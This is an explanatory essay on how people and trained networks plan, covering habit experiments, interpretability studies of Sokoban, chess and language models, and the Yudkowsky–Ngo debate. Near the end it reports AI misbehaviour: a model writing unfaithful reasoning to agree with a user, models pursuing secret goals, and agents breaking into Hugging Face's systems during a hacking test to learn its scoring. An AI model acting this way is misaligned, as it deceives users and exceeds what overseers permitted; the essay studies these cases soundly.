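Long practice often turns planned actions into habits in rats. If it does the same in people, those who have practised more should respond less to devaluation, as Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, 16 of them on one day and 15 over three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and pressed the keys again with nothing delivered. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

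De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce an effect of this kind, with 304 people in total. The last two experiments closely copied the original one.

| What people worked for | People | Amount of practice compared |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials with each signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal |
| Coins in a game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials with each signal |
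| Snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 key presses |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 key presses |

More practice did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of these experiments. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for the other wrist, and the fall was not significantly smaller after longer practice. In the coin and snack experiments, the results were about four times as likely if practice made no difference as if it did. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most practice were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least.

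De Wit and colleagues considered whether the original study had worked because its participants were in a noisy and possibly stressful scanner. They also learned that those participants had been told only on the first day that they need not keep pressing for food they didn't want. So the one-day group heard this shortly before the test, while the three-day group heard it two days earlier. That timing, rather than habit, might explain the difference between the groups.

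In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) then ran the snack experiment in several laboratories, following an analysis plan they had published in advance. Again, the amount of training made no difference overall. A later replication inside a scanner got almost the same result, so the scanner is unlikely to explain the original finding.

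The two teams noticed, however, that most people in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after eating the snack. They suggested that one day of the task is enough to form a habit, so further practice adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think those people were still pursuing a goal. Someone who is full may want the snack for later, hope to do well in the experiment, or press because there is nothing else to do.

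To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, and then announced that one of the two would now cost money. They analysed 107 people, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. The amount of training again had no reliable effect on how much people adjusted, and 71 of the 107 adjusted strongly. If one day were enough to form a habit, three days should not weaken it, but 56 per cent of people adjusted strongly after one day and 77 per cent after three.

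Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. People whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen less, compared with the other snack, tended to change their behaviour less. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits.

A large brain-scanning study supports the view that some people stop responding to outcomes. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) trained 199 people to swipe for gold and silver coins and then devalued one kind. Afterwards, many people swiped only for the coin that still had value, but many others divided their swipes about evenly between the two. The researchers had excluded anyone who performed poorly when offered a free choice between the coins, so the people who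 swiped evenly had apparently understood which coin was worthless.

Activity in the posterior putamen during training helped predict what each person would do. This region corresponds to the part of the striatum that rats need for habits. Given one person of each kind from a group it had not been trained on, the researchers' program correctly told them apart about 67 per cent of the time in healthy people and 74 per cent in psychiatric patients, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

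But some of the people who swiped evenly may not have been acting out of habit. Someone who wants the gold coin but has forgotten which swipe earns it will also divide her swipes evenly, because she lacks the part of the world model she needs to plan. Among the 108 healthy people in the main analysis, those who knew which swipe earned which coin were more likely to adjust, while knowing which swipe went with which signal did not predict habitual behaviour.

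Contingency degradation has not solved the problem either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version in which responding starts to prevent the reward, so anyone who keeps responding is working against their own interests. The test did not detect the habits that training should have produced.

Two other approaches have been more successful. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those who had practised one set far more were drawn to it when they answered in about half a second to a second. When they took around two and a half to three seconds, the effect was largely gone. A general weakness in pursuing goals would have affected the slower answers too, so the effect came from practice, which seems to have created a habit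 that people could override with a little more time.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moves the experiment out of the laboratory, where training is short and packed into a few sessions, and onto a smartphone app that participants could use to win rewards whenever they liked. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. This fits evidence from everyday life. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a habit, with a range from 18 to 254, and an experiment in which people who said they habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, though their habit made no difference in a meeting room.

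### How far ahead people search

The two-step task requires looking only one step beyond the first choice. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012) studied how people plan when there are too many possible futures to examine. They taught people a network of six places. Two moves led out of each place, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. People then had to plan up to eight moves in a row, which allows up to 2⁸ = 256 sequences.

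Most moves brought a small gain or loss, but a few brought a gain of 140 and a few led to a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. When people imagining a sequence of moves reached a large loss, they tended to stop there and ignore what came after it. For example, a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70 in total, while two gains of 20 are worth 40. Someone who stops at the loss values the first sequence at −70 and rejects it.

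Huys and colleagues estimated this by assigning one probability that a person would stop at an imagined step with a large loss, and another for all other steps. People were more likely to stop at a large loss, even in the group where doing so hurt their results most. Dislike of losses alone didn't explain this. A person who counts losses double would value the first sequence at −140 + 140 = 0, so the later win still affects her total. If she stops at the loss, the size of the later win makes no difference.

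Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this kind of pruning can make people miss the best sequence. Huys and colleagues regard it as a Pavlovian reflex, like the chicks' approach to their food, except that it interrupts planning and so influences which plans people consider. The pruning was stronger in people with more symptoms of low mood, although nobody's symptoms were severe enough for a diagnosis.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts search further ahead than novices. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found that the strongest did not look much deeper than the others, but seemed better at knowing which moves deserved attention. In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found that experts did plan further ahead in a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces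 on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

In a study of a board game, researchers fitted a program to each player's moves. The program extends the most promising line of play first. It scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, drops lines that look much worse than the best, and sometimes overlooks a feature. Planning depth is the average length of the line the fitted program follows. Depth increased with practice in the laboratory, and stronger players searched more deeply both there and in a mobile version with over a million players. They also overlooked fewer features. The program predicted response times and eye movements as well as moves, which suggests it captures something about how people think.

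The estimated number of moves a player looks ahead depends on how the program scores positions. A player who judges positions very well by eye may choose a move that the program could find only by searching further, much as DeepMind's chess network chose strong moves without search. Comparisons between players are more reliable than the depths themselves, because the researchers fitted the same kind of program to everyone. These comparisons show that expertise in this game includes deeper search as well as better judgement of positions. Games like this last only minutes. To stick to longer plans, people also need motivation, which Byrnes thinks comes largely from the approval of others.

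### Harmless acts that feel harmful

The experiments above concern what people do to get money, food or a win. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether an act can be aversive even when the person knows that nothing bad will follow. One group fired a fake gun in the experimenter's face, hit a false leg with a hammer and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table, among other things. Everyone knew the acts were harmless. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third made movements that took similar effort but didn't look harmful.

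The researchers measured how much the small blood vessels away from the heart narrowed, which is part of the body's response to stress. These vessels narrowed more in the people who performed the acts than in those who watched or made the neutral movements. Concern for a victim can't easily explain the difference, because there was no victim and the watchers saw the same scene.

In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), Cushman built a theory of moral judgement on the distinction that Daw and colleagues had tested. He proposed that people judge an act partly by forecasting its outcome and partly by a cached value attached to that type of act. A child who hits someone sees tears and gets told off, and after this happens enough times, hitting feels bad whatever it would achieve. Most people have never stabbed anyone, so they must have learned the value of stabbing by watching others or by generalising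 from milder acts.

Cushman used this to explain a well-known pair of dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people would pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Suppose each death counts as −1, so that in both dilemmas acting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. If pushing someone also carries a value of −6 stored from past experience, pushing the man scores −7, which is worse than −5, so the person does nothing. Pulling a switch carries no such stored value, so it stays at −1 and the person pulls it.

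On this account, part of what feels like valuing an act for its own sake is pseudoconsequentialism, a lasting effect of past consequences. This may not be the whole explanation. The man who returned a borrowed book might have done so because he accepts a principle about promises, however he came to accept it.

The people with the fake gun may have been forecasting after all, if pointing it at a face automatically made them imagine a wound and they reacted to that. The comparison with the watchers counts against this, because seeing the gun should have made them imagine the same wound. But pulling the trigger might make the image more vivid or bring to mind a different outcome, "I have killed him", which the watchers had no reason to imagine.

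In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, Ryan Miller, Ivar Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how upset they would be to see others in pain, and to perform harmless acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Discomfort about the acts better predicted how strongly people condemned harm in moral dilemmas. In another experiment, the unpleasantness of the act and the suffering it would cause each affected moral judgements separately. The aversion to such acts is therefore unlikely to be just sympathy with an imagined victim, but it could be an aversion to imagining oneself as a killer.

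A version of outcome devaluation could test the remaining possibility. The experimenter would change how bad the imagined result is, for example by telling people that the gun is modelled on one that fires paint. Stress that comes from imagining a death should fall at once, whereas stress that comes from a stored value for pointing guns at faces should fall only after people have done so repeatedly without harm. The result would be clearest if the gun looked the same whatever people were told.

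The people in the experiment correctly predicted that nobody would be hurt, and their bodies reacted anyway. If a forecast caused the reaction, as the opponent claims, it wasn't based on what they knew, so it didn't come from the world model they would use to plan. I find Cushman's explanation more plausible, mainly because it doesn't require a second forecast that contradicts the first. But the experiment measured stress rather than choice, and people performed the acts despite their discomfort. To show that a stored value changes what people do, researchers need cases in which someone gives up a better outcome to avoid the act, as many people say they would on the bridge.

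### What people report and how fast they answer

People's own reports may be an unreliable guide to whether they are planning. In Amsterdam, de Wit and colleagues asked people who had worked for snacks how automatic their pressing had felt. Those with three days of practice agreed more strongly than those with one day that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", yet they adjusted to devaluation just as readily. An action can therefore feel automatic while still depending on the value of its outcome. De Groot's chess players may have considered more lines than they described, since they could report only the ones they noticed, and someone who searches quickly may notice few of them.

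Reaction times don't depend on what people notice, and they can make other measures more reliable. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) found that estimates of how much a person plans were unstable when based on choices alone, and much more stable when reaction times and more rounds were added. A stable estimate can still measure the wrong thing, because someone who misunderstands the game in the same way twice will get the same misleading score both times.

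The speed of a single choice is also ambiguous evidence of forecasting. A person may answer quickly out of habit, or because they made a plan before the signal appeared, as when a player in the two-step task decides between rounds to go for the blue room. They may answer slowly because they are forecasting, or because two cached values are too close to decide between. In the experiment with time limits, the extra seconds allowed people to overcome a practised response, but they might have done so by recalling the current rule without imagining any outcome.

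The same difficulty affects claims that people mix planning with other processes. The evidence for a mixture is good, because people who were clearly planning still stopped following a line of thought when it reached a large loss, and people who knew that an act was harmless still reacted to it. It is much harder to say how the processes combine. A person may blend two scores in every choice, alternate between planning and habit, or follow a value stored during earlier planning, and all three can produce the same choices at the same speed. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find the forecast and interfere with it, which is much harder in a human brain than in an artificial network.

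## Evidence from trained neural networks

Engineers choose a neural network's general layout and a way of scoring its outputs, and training then adjusts its weights, sometimes billions of them, until the scores are good. Nobody specifies the steps the network follows to make a decision. It might use search, a huge collection of rules of thumb or a mixture of the two, and the engineers who trained it usually can't tell which.

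*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

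A learned optimiser may search using a different objective from the one its designers used to train it. Suppose they reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to look for routes to doors or to red things, and the difference would not show until it met a blue door.

A learned optimiser that searches among actions by their forecast outcomes is a planner. The definition of a learned optimiser also requires an explicit objective, whereas a planner's ranking of outcomes might be spread too diffusely through the network to count as explicit. Even a bottle cap's behaviour maximises some objective, so whether a system is a learned optimiser or a planner depends on its internal computation.

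Researchers can record every number inside a network, change any of them and run it again from the same starting point. To show that a network plans, they would need to find four things:

1. The network represents future states or actions.
2. Changing that representation changes what the network does now.
3. The network compares alternatives.
4. The comparison tracks worth, so that the option with the better forecast tends to win.

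A model's representation of the future is, by itself, weak evidence that it is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could probably predict its later outputs from its activations, but counting in twos requires no planning.

### Pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless early move can trap one in the wrong corner, which makes the level unsolvable.

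*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) trained an agent to play games such as Sokoban without giving it a planning algorithm. The agent's network has a memory and repeats its computation several times before each move. The rest of the design is general, so the agent could only learn to plan through ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents of this type later beat MuZero, which has a built-in search, at Sokoban. They also solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. This looks like planning, but a complicated set of learned rules might also benefit from extra time.

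Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined one of these agents with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Each of the agent's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. From these, the probes predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square, if ever, and which way it would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

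The researchers then edited the agent's plan in levels they had designed with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added numbers meaning "never" to the squares on the short route, and numbers meaning a step in the right direction to the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent switched to the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random changes of a similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes. So the agent represents its future actions, and those representations affect what it does.

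The evidence that the agent considers alternatives is weaker, and Bush and colleagues describe it as qualitative. In some of their examples, the agent seems to plan a direct route, find that it is blocked and replace it with a longer one. In others, it changes which box it will push to which target.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism in a similar network that could produce this behaviour. Some parts of the network's memory store which direction a box will move from each square. The connections between them encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a world model. The network uses these connections to extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, combining forward search with backward chaining. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along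 a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can form.

The Sokoban agent drops plans that don't work, and when two plans would work, it normally takes the shorter. It could do this without scoring the plans, because a network that extends every path one square at a time would often complete the shorter path first. But STRIPS was certainly a planner, and it ranked situations only by whether they satisfied the goal. By that standard, there is a good case that the Sokoban agent is a planner too, although the evidence that it weighs one workable plan against another is still incomplete.

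When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the plan they could read from it became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time that its representations of future moves became reliable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict their network's actions about 50 steps in advance from its internal plan. They also found that it walked in circles at the beginning of some levels, which gave it time to compute. Training had encouraged this behavior, although nobody had programmed the network to delay.

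### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally uses a neural network to guide its search. Researchers have studied the network alone, which processes a position once and assigns a probability to each legal move. The network resembles DeepMind's searchless chess network in design and strength. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, which makes it easier to study.

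In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

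To test this, they ran the network on each puzzle and again on a slightly altered board where the winning move worked less well. They copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the second run into the first, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. About two-thirds of the way through the network, patching the square the player would move to on the turn after the winning move had an average effect large enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive unrelated square in each puzzle would lower it only to about 37 per cent.

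One connection, a number among about 1.5 million of its kind, seemed to carry information from the later move's square back to the earlier one's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A probe also identified the square of the player's following move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

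These results are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and that these representations influence its choice of move, at least in difficult puzzles the researchers selected because look-ahead was likely. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they say they didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of one move made the other more likely. Disrupting a square that mattered only later in that line often had the same effect. The two lines therefore compete, and their later moves affect which one the network chooses. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves,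 though these were faint at that depth.

The opponent's reply, though part of a chess forecast, was hard to find in both studies. Disrupting the reply's square had little direct effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. Cruz accepts that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned to recognise a winning arrangement of rook and knight might also depend on the square where the rook will land.

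Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied cases where a chess network finds the right move but doesn't play it. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but the network's final choice was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". About half had solutions that ended in checkmate, some within two of the player's own moves.

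The network still looked ahead in these puzzles, even though it chose the wrong move. The square of the player's following move still influenced it, and a probe could identify that move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. The network also estimates who will win. Given the positions after the right move and after the move it had chosen, it rated the position after the right move higher in 97 per cent of cases.

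The network seems to have failed the forgotten puzzles because it was too cautious. In 87 per cent of them the solution involved giving up material, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The same change raised its success on an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. It newly solved 519 of these but failed 129 that it had solved before.

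The search that supplies the network's training examples would have put an average of 93 per cent of its weight on the right move in these puzzles, so the training target wasn't the problem. The network had apparently learned a preference for safe play, which suits most games, and applied it to these puzzles, where it was wrong. Similarly, habit kept rats from using what they knew about a lever until researchers switched off their infralimbic cortex.

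The network solved most of the ordinary puzzles, so its choices usually agree with the better forecast. But look-ahead is only one influence on its final move, and a researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

### Choosing a rhyme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or it could pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it.

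In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word in advance and writes a line that ends with it. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before Claude had written any of the second line, the researchers found an internal feature, a pattern of activity that stands for a concept, for "rabbit". When they suppressed this feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", and the words before it changed to fit the new ending.

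Hanna and Ameisen say that a language model plans only if its representation of a future word has two effects. It must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. Backward planning closely resembles backward chaining. A model that represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote it at the end, without preparing for it in earlier words, would meet only the first requirement.

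Hanna and Ameisen looked for both in Qwen-3, a family of openly available models, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. In one test, which required very little foresight, the model had to choose between "a" and "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is". The right choice depends on the next word, "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when the next word called for it. The largest model's features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong.

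In a second test by Hanna and Ameisen, the model has to produce "is" or "are" before giving the number of dogs left, and it had features for the number before it produced the verb. This test addresses the objection that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. It is much less plausible that the model stores "is 1" as a unit.

Experiments with rhyming couplets found little evidence of planning ahead. The largest Qwen-3 model in the study produced a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Replacing the rhyming sound stored at the end of the first line made the model switch to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. The model seemed to generate most of the line without using the stored sound, and to retrieve it only near the end. It did prepare for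 a few short phrases, such as "in the night".

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break, before the second line began, could predict the coming rhyme much better than a probe placed one word later. This result alone might suggest that all three of these models plan.

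The researchers then replaced the numbers each model had computed at the line break with numbers from a couplet that had a different rhyme. The largest Gemma-3 model, with 27 billion weights, switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. The replacement had almost no effect on the other models, which kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The rhyme could be read from their numbers at the line break, but they weren't using that information. The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of couplets and ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between them, though the contrast with the other models is clear. Size can't fully explain the difference, since one of the other models was more than twice as large.

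None of these experiments tests whether a model picks a rhyme because it forecasts a better line. Claude could have ended its line with either "rabbit" or "habit", and it isn't known whether it chose "rabbit" by comparing the lines each would produce. The meaning of "better" is also unclear, since a language model first learns to predict text, and the preferred word may just be the more probable one. So Claude represented a rhyme, the representation influenced the line, and Claude did a little backward chaining from it, but there is no clear evidence that it ranked the options.

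The open models in these studies are small compared with the leading models of 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so its near absence in Qwen-3 is poor evidence that larger models lack it. They suspect that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, where a model must continue from its own output, might encourage planning more.

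### Plans written out as text

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, so people can read the steps, unlike the hidden planning in the rhyme studies. A model booking a trip might list two trains, work out when each arrives and choose the earlier one. This text appears to show every part of consequentialist cognition, including the comparison and ranking that are hard to find in activations.

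A model's written reasoning may not have produced its choice. Hanna and Ameisen mention cases in which this reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in which a user had suggested an answer to a hard calculation. Claude worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it. This was also backward chaining, but the goal was to agree with the user, even though Claude presented the steps as working out the correct answer.

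Written reasoning is easy to experiment on. Someone could edit the model's reasoning so that the first train arrives at five o'clock instead of two, then let the model continue. If it now books the second train, the forecast in the text affected its choice. If it still books the first, it probably didn't use the written comparison to choose.

Activations can reveal planning that a model never writes down, but the hidden plans that researchers have found in language models cover at most a line of text. Text can hold a plan for a whole project, so a model that rereads its own notes might plan over long periods even if it looks only slightly ahead in a single pass through the network. Researchers have read models' written reasoning and caught some of them working towards secret goals. Hanna and Ameisen point out that this method would be less reliable if hidden planning were stronger, though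 they saw little complex planning of that kind in Qwen-3.

### Reading a goal from the inside

Detecting a plan in a network is easier than identifying the goal it serves. Some researchers have tried to detect goals directly by training a classifier to distinguish the activations of networks they consider goal-directed from those of other networks. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work, because different networks, or even different parts of one network, may pursue the same goal by quite different means. A classifier that has learned to detect a goal such as reaching cheese in one network may therefore fail to detect it in another.

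They also argue that a goal isn't always wholly inside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese but represent only "something yellow". A perfect reading of its brain would find a representation of yellow things but none of cheese, although its searching has always led to cheese. The agent that might be looking for red things rather than doors raises the same problem, because what it represents may differ from what its behaviour achieves in its usual surroundings.

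To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than guessing.

This is a fair warning against a universal goal detector, but it does little to weaken the Sokoban and chess results. The classifiers received raw weights, not activations, and had to generalise from some networks to others. Bush and colleagues trained and used their probes on the same agent, and confirmed the readings by changing its behaviour. However, their probes show where the boxes will go, not whether the agent values boxes on targets or something that has always accompanied that outcome.

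### Testing language models by what they do

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of interpreting activations. In *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tested language models by comparing each model's results with what its measured abilities would allow.

Suppose a model has to find the cheapest of several flights and book it. In separate tests, it finds the cheapest flight 90 per cent of the time and books correctly 80 per cent of the time. If it used both abilities fully, and its errors were independent, it would succeed in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of attempts. If it actually succeeds in 54 per cent, it achieves three-quarters of what it could. A weaker model whose abilities allowed only 54 per cent would count as fully directed at the task if it reached that rate. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell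 short of what their abilities allowed.

The score is a poor test of planning. A model with a well-practised routine for booking flights would get full marks without forecasting anything. A planner might lose marks because it is worse at combining two steps than at doing them separately, or because it has a goal other than booking the flight.

Outside controlled tests, the process is harder to identify. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In a report that August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test was scored. The case shows that agents can sustain a varied, coordinated effort that nobody asked for, which is naturally described as a means to an end, but we can't tell from it how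 they came to make that effort. They may have forecast that knowing the scoring would help them and attacked for that reason, or training may have rewarded attention to scoring so often that they pursued it without any such forecast. One way to find out would be to repeat the test in a sealed simulation, tell some of the agents that nobody would use the score, and see whether they immediately stopped trying to learn how it was calculated.

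## The dispute over whether highly capable minds must reason this way

Over two days in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who both work on AI safety, argued on a chat server about whether a machine could understand far more than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals. If such a machine is possible, people could use it to work out how to make more powerful machines safe. Ngo thought this was a real prospect, but Yudkowsky mostly didn't. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to treat any of his replies as his main argument, because what he says depends on where the other person is stuck.

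### Hard problems as searches

Yudkowsky described hard problems as searches for an input whose result scores high. A mathematician looks for a sequence of steps that proves a theorem, an engineer for a design that will bear the load, and a courtier for words that will win over the king. In each case, very few of the vast number of possible inputs work. Yudkowsky thinks the methods that are good at finding them overlap heavily, so training a system hard on one kind of problem also gives it much of what it needs for others.

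He compared this to driving. A training process that produces a good driver of red cars also produces a good driver of blue ones, whether or not anyone wants that. The developers might teach the system to refuse blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them. Yudkowsky accepted that someone could in principle build a driver that can only handle red cars, but he predicted that present training methods would first find one that can handle both.

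He took part of his evidence from the human brain, which has a region for vision but none for designing cars, so people must design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes. On his account, selection favoured ancestors who chipped good handaxes and outwitted each other, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power plants. He also pointed to GPT-3, a language model that had a simpler design and did a wider range of tasks than even he had argued for in 2008. His opponent then, the economist Robin Hanson, had expected machines to need separate training for each domain.

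Ngo suggested that a mind might be organised around obedience as easily as around making paperclips. Yudkowsky replied by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. A hunter-gatherer who wants food can work out what to do in a drought, a flood or an unfamiliar valley, whereas a rulebook equally good at getting food would need a separate instruction for each situation and would be unmanageably long. Jaan Tallinn, who read the exchange, added that people may still prefer rule-followers, despite their lower competence, because they are easier to trust.

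Arbital gives a further reason to expect planners. Natural selection makes no forecasts, but it optimised so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who plan. Training might hit on planning in the same way, because planning is among the most effective ways to score high. This shows that a process without foresight can produce planners, but it is little evidence of how often that happens, since selection also produced countless successful organisms, such as butterflies, that give no sign of planning. Yudkowsky thought it possible but unlikely that a machine could engineer microscopic devices using only specialised abilities, as a beaver builds dams. He noted that no animal has evolved to smelt iron for its claws. Ngo answered that evolution also fails at things engineers find trivial, such as rotating wheels.

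Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet. In his view, the work itself is consequentialist, regardless of what system does it. He imagined a time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips, and counted it as consequentialist even though it has no thoughts.

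This use of the word is broader than consequentialist cognition, which requires a forecast. Almost by definition, a machine that can do very hard things steers the world towards unlikely results. Whether it does so by forecasting, ranking and searching is a separate question, and DeepMind's chess network shows that a machine can achieve a lot with stored scores. Stored scores are most useful when new situations resemble old ones, so the argument that a capable machine must really plan is strongest for tasks that nobody has done before.

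### Understanding without agency

By "agentic", Ngo meant roughly having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. He argued that people are agentic because their ancestors constantly had to survive in a harsh world, among rivals, where power was an advantage. Genes also pass on little knowledge, so each person has to learn almost everything again, which favoured minds that could cope with new tasks. Developers don't train neural networks under these conditions, and GPT-3 could already do a range of reasoning tasks while hardly pursuing any goals.

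Ngo's clearest example was a system trained to prove theorems, which might become far better than any mathematician without having goals about the world. He also imagined a system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be brilliant at interpreting the data but lose track of its task if left running for a month, because it had never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on sequences of about 380 tokens, could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase, but Yudkowsky said that even a hundredfold increase wouldn't surprise him.

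Yudkowsky and Ngo each thought ignorance was biasing the other. Yudkowsky said people who don't know what two skills have in common will think them more separate than they are, while Ngo said people who don't know how skills work will lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this also happens, since someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that every mind can both see and hear. Neither point shows how closely theorem proving and scheming are related. Yudkowsky believed he could see the common structure but said he had never managed to explain it, so others have little to check.

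They disagreed less about theorem proving. Yudkowsky observed that people pursue many goals when they do mathematics, proving smaller results on the way to larger ones. But he thought a machine might prove a hard theorem using a huge stock of shallow patterns and a deep search, and that it could plausibly be superhuman at this without being agentic. However, he couldn't think of a theorem whose proof would save the world. He considered science more dangerous because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world. Designing an experiment also takes planning, because the scientist has to search for a set-up whose results will tell those hypotheses apart.

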